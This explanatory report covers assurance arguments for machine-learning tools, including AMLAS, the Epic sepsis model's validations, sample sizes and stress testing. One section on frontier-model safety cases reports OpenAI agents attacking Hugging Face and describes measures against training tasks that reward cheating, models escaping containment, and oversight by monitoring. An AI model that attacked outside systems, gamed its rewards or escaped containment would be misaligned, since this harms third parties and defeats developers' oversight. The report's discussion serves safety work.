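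A tool called DeepCert can add a mathematical proof that, for the images in the verification set, no amount of simulated fog below a certain level, ε, will make the model misclassify the sign. This is stronger than testing a few fog levels, because it also rules out failures between them. A separate method deals with small changes that might make the detector miss the sign altogether. Such proofs take a lot of computing, and developers cannot yet produce them for many of the large networks that industry uses.

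Paterson and colleagues then reason that the developers may argue the detector is robust enough if 0.5 is more fog than the car should meet in normal operation. This conclusion needs more support than the graph provides. The proof applies only to the images tested and to fog that behaves like the mathematical model. Somebody also has to translate ε = 0.5 into something observable, such as visibility in metres, before anyone can decide whether the car may drive in a particular fog.

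The final step also leaves out the original aim of matching a highly competent human driver, because it compares the detector's limit only with the expected weather. Supporting the original claim would require testing drivers on the same images or on a foggy road. Without such a test, the developers should claim only that the detector meets its pass mark up to a stated level of fog.

At the deployment stage, the developers check whether the installed model differs from the one that passed verification. In the example, they use the software library TensorFlow, but the car's small computer needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite. The conversion stores the model's parameters less precisely, which can reduce its performance, so the developers must repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware. They also log their assumptions about the hardware, the sensors and the incoming images,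 so that others can check these assumptions during use.

### How well AMLAS has been tested

Engineers have applied AMLAS to systems including an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians and a satellite for detecting wildfires. AMLAS has also informed guidance for defence, healthcare and the car industry. These applications show that people can follow the method, but not that the resulting tools cause fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method. Their open questions include how to define precise safety metrics, justify data requirements on safety grounds, and keep the evidence valid once a tool is in use.

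AMLAS fits reinforcement learning less well. Hawkins and colleagues suggested in 2021 that it could help with safety requirements and data for reinforcement learning, but Paterson and colleagues still call for further work to adapt it. Festor and colleagues used AMLAS for the AI Clinician, but Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were a significant challenge in that work.

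Verification is probably harder still. Developers can check a stop-sign detector's answers against correct labels. But when the AI Clinician recommends a different dose from the one a doctor gave, the records don't show what would have happened to the patient on that dose. The pattern's claim that the model meets its requirements on new data still makes sense, but the usual test for it isn't available.

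### From the model to the whole system

The wildfire satellite shows why a model's argument has to be part of a larger one. A neural network on board looks for fires in the satellite's images and sends alerts to the ground. Habli and colleagues list four safety requirements for the alert service:

- It must locate a fire to within 200 metres.
- It must inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start.
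- It must identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures in the area.
- It must raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month.

Better training can make the network more accurate, but meeting the three-hour limit also depends on when the satellite passes overhead and how quickly people on the ground relay the alert. If the satellite passes four hours after a fire starts, the alert will be too late even if the detector is perfect.

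Habli and colleagues propose the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument to connect these levels. The top level is an argument about whether using the system is ethically acceptable. The system argument below it covers hazards, people, equipment and organisation. Arguments about individual models support the system argument, and AMLAS supplies the pattern for models trained for a specific purpose.

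The system argument has to show that the tool is safe inside its operating conditions and remains safe when it leaves them. One way to do this is to limit the effects of the model's errors. In a drone with a learned stabiliser, for example, a simple monitor can block sudden large changes before they reach the propellers. The developers may then need less evidence about the model itself, because the monitor keeps some of its errors from affecting the flight. This works less well for an image classifier, since a monitor usually can't check independently what is in the picture.

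The operating conditions must also reflect how people work in practice. Hospital procedure may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may order the drug verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that requires an electronic prescription before proceeding would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Habli and colleagues cite a study that mapped such variations in intensive care before anyone tried to automate the work.

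### Claims about fairness and explanation

Argument-based assurance can support claims about more than safety. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, have used it for claims about fairness and explanation. Habli and colleagues build their ethical argument from four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. They cite Burr and Leslie's work as an alternative that builds the argument from the bottom up.

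The top claim in their argument about justice is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Its sub-claims are that no group bears only the risks and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The top claim would be in doubt if the hypothetical sepsis alert met its overall requirement but missed most cases among patients taking steroids. The developer would then have to improve the alert for these patients, protect them in another way or explain why the difference is acceptable.

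A claim about explanation needs evidence from the people who receive the explanation. For the sepsis tool, the claim might be that a nurse can tell from the screen which readings triggered the alert. An accurate list of the model's 30 most influential inputs could still fail, because a nurse has no time to read it. Habli and colleagues propose judging explanations by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which concern how much one says and whether it is true, relevant and clear.

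Ethical claims are harder to test than a limit on missed cases, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning principles into requirements. Their example is a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress at home. The robot has to monitor a person who is partly undressed, and more monitoring may make the person safer but give them less privacy. A written argument can show who decided how much privacy to give up and what reasons they gave, but it can't settle how much is right.

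### Systems without a fixed specification

Engineers are working to put language models, and models that process both images and text, into self-driving vehicles. In the BIG argument, the safety argument for a model with a specific purpose can rest on a separate argument about the general-purpose model it is built on. The AMLAS claim about data then becomes hard to support, because a car maker can inspect its own driving images but may not know what data another company used to train the general-purpose model.

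Lee and colleagues point out that the other company may also change the model without telling its customers. A traditional safety case assumes that the certified system stays the same until its owner changes it. They give two more reasons why such cases fit modern AI badly: developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities after training, so they cannot list them all in a specification, and many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against.

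Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, including some older non-AI work on safety cases, and classified the claims, arguments and evidence they found. A claim may, for example, state that a system has a property, stays within a limit or lacks a dangerous ability. They then developed templates and four reusable patterns from this material. The patterns cover abilities discovered through testing, comparisons where no right answer exists, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds.

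The comparison pattern is useful but easy to overrate. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. When nobody can say what score a bid deserves, the developer may argue that the system is no worse than the human assessors it would assist or replace. The developer also needs some evidence about the quality of the assessors' decisions, because nobody formally tested the assessors either. If they favour familiar suppliers, a system that agrees closely with them will do the same, and the agreement will look like good evidence.

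Developers can use the review to find forms of argument they might otherwise overlook. They can't use it to judge which forms are reliable, because it records what researchers have proposed, not whether the systems later proved safe.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition of a safety case that refers to a given context, but a frontier model may have millions of users and no single context. Developers therefore often base their safety argument on what the model can do. One template that Lee and colleagues discuss starts from the claim that a model does not have an unacceptable ability to carry out cyberattacks. It divides this claim into sub-claims and supports them with capability test results.

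An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability depends on how hard the testers tried to draw that ability out. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed with better instructions or more tools, so the failure supports the argument only for the combinations of instructions and tools that were tested. The argument may need new evidence whenever someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to other software.

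Habli and colleagues object that this work concentrates on the model and neglects the surroundings in which harm occurs. A model's knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, causes harm only if someone has the intention and resources to use it. They are right that measures outside the model can reduce this risk. But if a company offers a model to the public, we can reasonably assume that some users will have bad intentions. The safety case must therefore include an argument about the model's abilities, as well as arguments about safeguards and about each important use.

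Some developers now apply the idea to training as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The statement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

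According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model, inside or outside the company. Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence about three kinds of protection: removing flaws in the training tasks that reward cheating, containing the model so that it cannot escape its test environment, and monitoring what it does. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions.

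A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes how OpenAI plans to review these cases. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

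A training run suits a safety case better than a public release in one respect, because the developer controls the computers, the network and who has access, much as the operator of a nuclear plant controls its site. But the model changes throughout the run, so test results from the first week may not hold in the fourth. The safety case therefore has to rely heavily on containment and monitoring, and the developer has to keep testing whether both still work as the model becomes more capable.

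OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment system. These attempts can provide direct evidence for a claim about containment if the attacking models are at least as capable as the model in training. When the model in training is stronger than any earlier one, the company must also argue that the containment will hold against it.

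## Testing on new cases, and how many cases a claim needs

Most safety cases for learned tools rest on test scores, like the invented sepsis alert's 1,660 timely alerts in 2,000 cases. How far that score applies to next year's patients depends on where the 2,000 cases came from, whether the developer had already used them for something else, and how many there were.

### The order of work

The developer divides the data into training and test sets before training anything, and has to keep all of a patient's records in the same set. If the records were divided at random, a patient admitted to hospital four times in a year might have three admissions in the training data and the fourth in the test data. The model could then do well on the fourth because it had learned that patient's unusual but stable blood results.

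If the developer wants to sell the alert to other hospitals, the test data should include patients from a hospital that contributed no training data. The test data should also come from a later period than the training data, because the alert will always be used on patients who arrive after its training ended.

Next, the developer freezes the tool by storing an exact copy of the model, the steps that clean the data and fill in missing values, the threshold (the score above which the tool alerts), and rules such as one alert per patient. The threshold is easy to forget. If a developer picks it after looking at the test results so that the tool catches 80% of cases, the 80% is their choice, and only the number of false alarms is a finding.

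The developer then runs the frozen tool once on the held-back data and compares the results with the pass marks. If the tool passes, the next step is external validation, which means testing it on cases from places or periods that played no part in its development. If it fails, the developer can repair it, but the next test needs new cases because the old ones have influenced the design. New cases are expensive, which makes it tempting to reuse the old ones.

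### Two ways a score becomes too good

Leakage means that the model benefits in testing from information it won't have in use. This can happen, for example, when the same patient's admissions appear in both the training and test data. A less obvious kind of leakage involves timing, and the sepsis model made by Epic, the records-software company, shows how much it can matter.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in the university's hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The model did so 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores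 from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The researchers suspect that the model was relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they think a patient may have sepsis, and those orders go into the record that the model uses. A model can predict sepsis very accurately from these orders without giving doctors new information.

External validation might not expose this kind of leak. Doctors in other hospitals also order cultures when they suspect sepsis, so the model could score just as highly there. To find the leak, testers have to cut off each patient's record at a point when an alert would still be useful. Leakage through shared patients is easier to find, because the score falls when testers run the model on new patients.

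Reusing one test set produces a different error, even if no information leaks into the model's inputs. Suppose the developer of the invented sepsis alert tries 20 versions on the same 200 sepsis cases, and every version truly catches 80%. By chance, each result will typically be about three percentage points too high or too low. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will on average appear to catch about 85%, but it will still catch only 80% after the developer releases it.

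This drop appears even on new patients from the same hospital and month, which distinguishes it from distribution shift. It is larger when the developer has tried more versions or used fewer cases. One remedy is to have someone outside the team hold the test data and log every use.

### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

The Michigan study used the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. AUC measures discrimination, or how well a model separates the two groups. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

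The AUC depends heavily on which patients are in the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the north-eastern United States. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and most of them are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUC was 0.75. That figure is more relevant to a tool like the invented sepsis alert, which scores only admitted patients.

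Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should develop it. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who acts on any risk above 10% would then overlook patients whose real risk is 15%.

Dutta and colleagues divided the model's scores, which run from 0 to 100, by 100 and compared them with the observed risks. For the sepsis definition on which the model had been trained, the average gap was five percentage points. Only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, so this gap was larger than the average risk. They conclude that calibration was relatively poor and note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have almost no gap on this measure but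 would be useless for deciding whom to examine.

The invented alert's requirements concern what happens at one threshold, so the developer has to report the sensitivity, the hit rate and the number of alerts staff will receive at that threshold. Discrimination and calibration can't show that the alert meets those requirements. Discrimination is more useful earlier, for comparing candidate models before anyone has chosen a threshold. Calibration matters most when staff see the predicted risk and not just an alert.

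### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes the validation as a retrospective cohort study, using existing records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

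The model's AUC was 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays. At a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

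Epic replied that the study had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true of any alert, but it doesn't defend the model, because raising the threshold would make it miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it was already missing. Two emergency departments in Houston later used the same threshold of 6, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes as the one Epic recommended.

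Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the AUC was so much lower than Epic's because the two analyses defined sepsis differently, not because Epic's was wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in official quality measures and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

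The validation therefore changed the patients, the definition and the timing at once. The later Michigan study suggests that timing accounted for a large part of the difference, because the model reached 0.87 in the same hospital when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. If so, a hospital that repeated Epic's method on its own patients might have got a reassuring result.

Other hospitals also found weak performance. Patel and colleagues combined three studies, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and obtained an average AUC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The large number of patients makes each hospital's AUC estimate precise, but doesn't make it a good prediction of the AUC at a new hospital.

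In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues tested a sepsis-alert model on 145,885 emergency visits in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases in the six hours after an alert. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

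The largest evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, including Michigan's. All four had retrained the model on local data. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the company's own estimate, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right.

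The old problem with timing also seems much smaller. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores given before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected), the AUC fell by about 0.02 and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no fall when they excluded scores given after clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics. But excluding scores given after the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75 for the definition used in training. Another measure of accuracy rose, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, and the fall isn't clear evidence of leakage.

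Three evaluations can be compared at roughly the same sensitivity. The third, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint), tested the version without local training in three hospitals around Boston. The table counts each hospital visit once.

| Evaluation | Visits | Local training | AUC | Sensitivity | Hit rate |
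| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues set the 60% sensitivity in the first row themselves, choosing the threshold in each health system that would produce it, so that they could compare false alarms. The threshold needed ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get an alert that performs very differently.

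The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if a basic blood count isn't available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share the model caught in advance from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is reasonable for studying the model, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alert needs the lower figure.

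Tuttle and colleagues show how much the unit of counting matters. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they counted by visit, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis. This ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

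They then checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated silencing the alert for eight hours after it went off, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later true one. Other evaluations that counted individual scores got better results, including Wong and colleagues, who found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Differences in local training, hospitals and methods could all explain the gap. Hourly counting is closer to a nurse's experience, but a hospital that examines each patient only once after an alert may learn more from the count by visit.

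The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same visits and found 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, with AUCs of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. The definition with the highest AUC did not have the highest hit rate, which is another reason to settle the definition before the test.

Dutta and colleagues found that, at a threshold that caught 82% of cases, only 11% of the revised model's alerts were right. Sepsis was rarer among their patients than in the invented hospital, where 4% of patients develop it. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 15% of alerts would be right there, which is still below the required 20%. This conversion is rough because admitted patients differ from emergency visitors, but it suggests that the invented alert's two requirements are hard to meet together.

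Hospitals choosing other tools may have much less information. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of all 168 such devices authorised in 2024. Only 49 summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity, and 26 reported patients' race or ethnicity.

### How many cases the sepsis alert needs

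A measured sensitivity is an estimate, and a 95% interval shows how precise it is. If testers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. For a sensitivity s measured on n sepsis cases, the interval is approximately

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

To get a margin of d, the developer needs

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s)/d².

If the invented alert's true sensitivity is about 85%, a margin of five percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15/0.05², or about 196 sepsis cases. Since 4% of patients develop sepsis, the developer has to collect 196/0.04 = 4,900 admissions, about five weeks' worth at the invented hospital.

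Reaching the same precision for a subgroup takes far longer than five weeks. For a group that makes up 10% of patients and has the same rate of sepsis, the hospital would need 49,000 admissions, nearly a year's worth. For a group that makes up 1%, it would need almost ten years, by which time the hospital would have changed. Dutta and colleagues planned their sample size in advance and had nearly 200,000 visits, yet one of their racial categories contained only 36 sepsis cases. The interval for that group's average hit rate across thresholds ran from 9% to 32%.

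Even for the whole hospital, 196 cases may be too few. The alert must catch at least 80% of cases, and the developer wants the whole interval to lie above that. If the measured sensitivity is exactly 85%, the interval just reaches down to 80%. But an alert with a true sensitivity of 85% has about an even chance of scoring below 85% in a given test, and the interval would then extend below 80%. To have an 80% chance of getting the whole interval above the requirement, the developer needs about 470 cases, or nearly 12,000 admissions.

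The invented test with 2,000 cases does better. Its measured sensitivity of 83% has an interval of about 81% to 85%, all above the pass mark. The hit rate of 21%, measured on 7,900 alerts, has an interval from just above 20% to about 22%. The hit rate also passes, but a small change in the share of patients with sepsis could make it fail.

### Failures too rare to see

Some hazards should almost never occur. For example, the invented alert's hazard list included an alert appearing in the wrong patient's record. If testers see no such failures, they need to know what zero failures can prove.

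Let p be the chance of failure in each case. The chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, testers need enough cases that a tool with that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

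n ≈ 3/p.

This is the rule of three. It also works in reverse. After n cases without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 alert in 10,000 goes to the wrong record, they need about 30,000 alerts without a mistake, which would take nearly four years at the invented hospital's limit of 8,000 alerts a year. After one perfect year, the rate could still be about 1 in 2,700, or three misplaced alerts a year.

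A good tool can also fail this test. A tool that sends only one alert in 20,000 to the wrong record is twice as reliable as it needs to be, but it still has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 alerts. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test, of about 47,000 alerts, in which one failure is acceptable. They have to decide this beforehand, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives the tool a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

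Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving car would have to travel 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

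A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Driving alone therefore can't provide the evidence needed about road deaths before release, though simulation can produce rare failures faster.

### What earlier evidence can add

These calculations leave out everything the developer knew before the test. For example, the developer may know that a simple program checks the patient's identity before each alert, or that an earlier product used the same link to the records system for years without a mistake. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge. The assessor uses it to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raises or lowers these probabilities based on the test results.

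Nobody can honestly specify a whole prior distribution. An assessor may be fairly sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 but have no idea how likely 1 in 3,000 is compared with 1 in 5,000. If an analyst picks a convenient curve to fill in these details, the curve may affect the result more than the test does.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, for instance that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the least favourable one. Suppose the target is a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts all of the 80% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate the statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable tool is most likely to pass the test.

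Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the target. After n cases without a failure, the confidence that the tool meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Starting from 80% prior confidence, reaching 95% confidence takes about 17,300 failure-free cases. Starting from 90%, it takes about 8,300, but from 50% it takes about 32,700, slightly more than the rule of three requires without any prior evidence.

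The two methods support different statements. Under the rule of three, a tool at the unacceptable rate would pass the test only 5% of the time. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a probability that this particular tool is acceptable. That is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it takes more evidence if the assessor starts out unsure.

The conclusion then depends on whether the 80% is justified. An assessor can reasonably defend that figure for a short program that checks patient identities, because engineers can read all of it and perhaps prove that it works. Defending it for a large learned model is much harder. Because of underspecification, good results from an earlier version are weak evidence about a retrained one. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test, so whoever reviews the safety case should examine the starting figure as carefully as the test results.

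### What every count assumes

These numbers all hold only if the cases are independent. The revised Epic model produced a median of 93 scores per patient in Michigan, and scores from the same patient are not independent. Patients on the same ward also resemble each other and share staff. If testers have m cases from each ward, and ρ is the correlation between cases on the same ward, the effective number of independent cases is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 2,000 sepsis cases in the invented hospital come equally from 20 wards, with a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to only about 336 independent cases, and the margin around a sensitivity of 85% grows from 1.6 percentage points to 3.8.

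The labels have to be correct too. If staff notice only half of the alerts that go to the wrong record, 30,000 alerts without a reported failure show only that the rate is below 2 in 10,000. The problem is worse for sepsis, because the definition used by Wong and colleagues in 2026 counts only patients for whom somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as not having it, so if the model correctly raised an alert for that patient, the study recorded a false alarm. Alerts could help these patients most, and a larger sample would still misclassify them.

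An interval also applies only while conditions stay the same. It accounts for chance variation in which patients arrived during the test, but not for later changes such as a new virus or a slower laboratory.

Finally, the model must not change. Each failure-free case is evidence about the version that handled it, so after an update the developer has to start again, justify carrying over some of the old evidence, or compare the new version directly with the old one. This makes the driving example even less practical, because the 100 cars would have to run the same software for all 12.5 years.

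## Designing stress tests

A test on ordinary cases estimates how a tool performs on average, and a larger sample only makes that estimate more precise. A stress test checks one specific expectation about the tool's behaviour. Testers write down the expectation, then choose or alter inputs to try to disprove it. Suppose the developer of a sepsis alert expects that its decisions don't depend on which nurse recorded the readings. If changing the nurse's name makes the alert disappear for even one patient, the expectation is false. If testers find no such case among 10,000 patients, they have good reason to believe the expectation, but the next patient could still be an exception.

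Most useful expectations are less strict than this. Developers usually expect a tool to keep most of its performance under harder conditions, so they have to decide how much loss is acceptable. As with any pass mark, they should set this limit before they see the results.

### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types: stratified, shifted and contrastive.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups, such as age bands or wards, and compares the results. It needs no new data, but each group must contain enough cases. In the invented example, 200 of the 2,000 yearly sepsis cases are in patients taking steroids, and the pass mark could be catching at least 150 of them (75%). An alert that really catches 80% of such cases would fail this test less than 5% of the time, and one that really catches 70% would pass about 7% of the time. With a pass mark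 of 80%, the better alert would fail nearly half the time.

A shifted test measures performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. Testers can alter existing data, for example by blurring every image, or collect new data with different equipment. For the sepsis alert, they could replay a year of stored records with every blood result arriving four hours late. This delay is outside the operating conditions, which assume that results arrive within two hours, so the pass mark can be lower than the usual 80%. If it is 70%, the alert must reach staff before treatment in at least 1,400 of the 2,000 cases. The alert in the earlier example, which was in time for only 1,160 cases after the laboratory closed, would fail. The hospital could still use it if someone switches it off when the laboratory is slow.

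A contrastive test compares the tool's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. The share of pairs whose outputs differ is called the flip rate. It can reveal problems that a shifted test misses. Suppose a change makes the sepsis alert miss 100 cases it used to catch and catch 100 it used to miss. Its sensitivity stays the same, but its decision has changed for 200 patients.

One contrastive test for the sepsis alert would move every entry in a patient's record six hours later, keeping the gaps between entries the same. The patient is just as ill, so the decision should rarely change. The developer might allow the decision to change for 1% of the 50,000 records. All 500 of these patients could be among the 2,000 with sepsis, so the developer should also set a limit for that group, such as no more than 20 changed decisions.

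### Why testers need the exact model

D'Amour and colleagues' experiments on underspecification provide the strongest reason for stress testing. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially damaged versions, and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

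| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in the average shows that pixelation is hard for ResNet-50, and the larger standard deviation shows that the copies had learned to deal with it to different degrees. Two copies one standard deviation either side of the average would score about 22% and 17% on pixelated images, but their scores on ordinary images would probably be almost the same. A copy's score on ordinary images also did not predict its score on damaged ones. The problem remained in BiT, a bigger model trained on more data. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its copies differed more than ResNet-50's on images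 with altered contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models, differing only in the seed, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic with that camera would get different risk estimates depending on the seed.

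Their experiment with hospital records is closest to the sepsis alert. They trained 15 models to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Most patients had a routine kidney blood test in the morning, while those who needed closer watching also had it at other times. A model could therefore use the time of a test as a sign of how worried the staff were. The researchers shifted the times in the test records, then also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and spread further apart. In two models that differed only in the seed, these alterations mostly changed decisions for different patients or different times.

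Some of this fall may be justified. Kidney function varies over the day, and the removed tests contained real medical information, so a good model could reasonably have used both the time of day and those tests. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so models did not need it to score highly. The ordinary test also did not penalize models for relying on it.

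A stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. A developer who tests a model, then runs the same training code again and releases the new copy, has not tested the released model. A model's score on one stress test is also usually a poor guide to its score on another, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they trained 100 versions of a language model. Because trained copies vary, a developer can train several candidates and choose the one that does best under stress. The chosen model then needs a further test on new cases, as does any model picked as the best of several.

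### Tests that need no correct answers

For a stratified or shifted test, someone has to establish which patients had sepsis. The six-hour test doesn't require this, because testers only compare two decisions about the same patient. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when they can't determine the right output for each input but know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare.

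Testers can change an input and check that the tool's output stays the same or, for other kinds of change, that it doesn't move in the wrong direction. If they raise the lactate level in a patient's record and change nothing else, the sepsis alert's risk score shouldn't fall. They can check this on all 50,000 stored records, including those of patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

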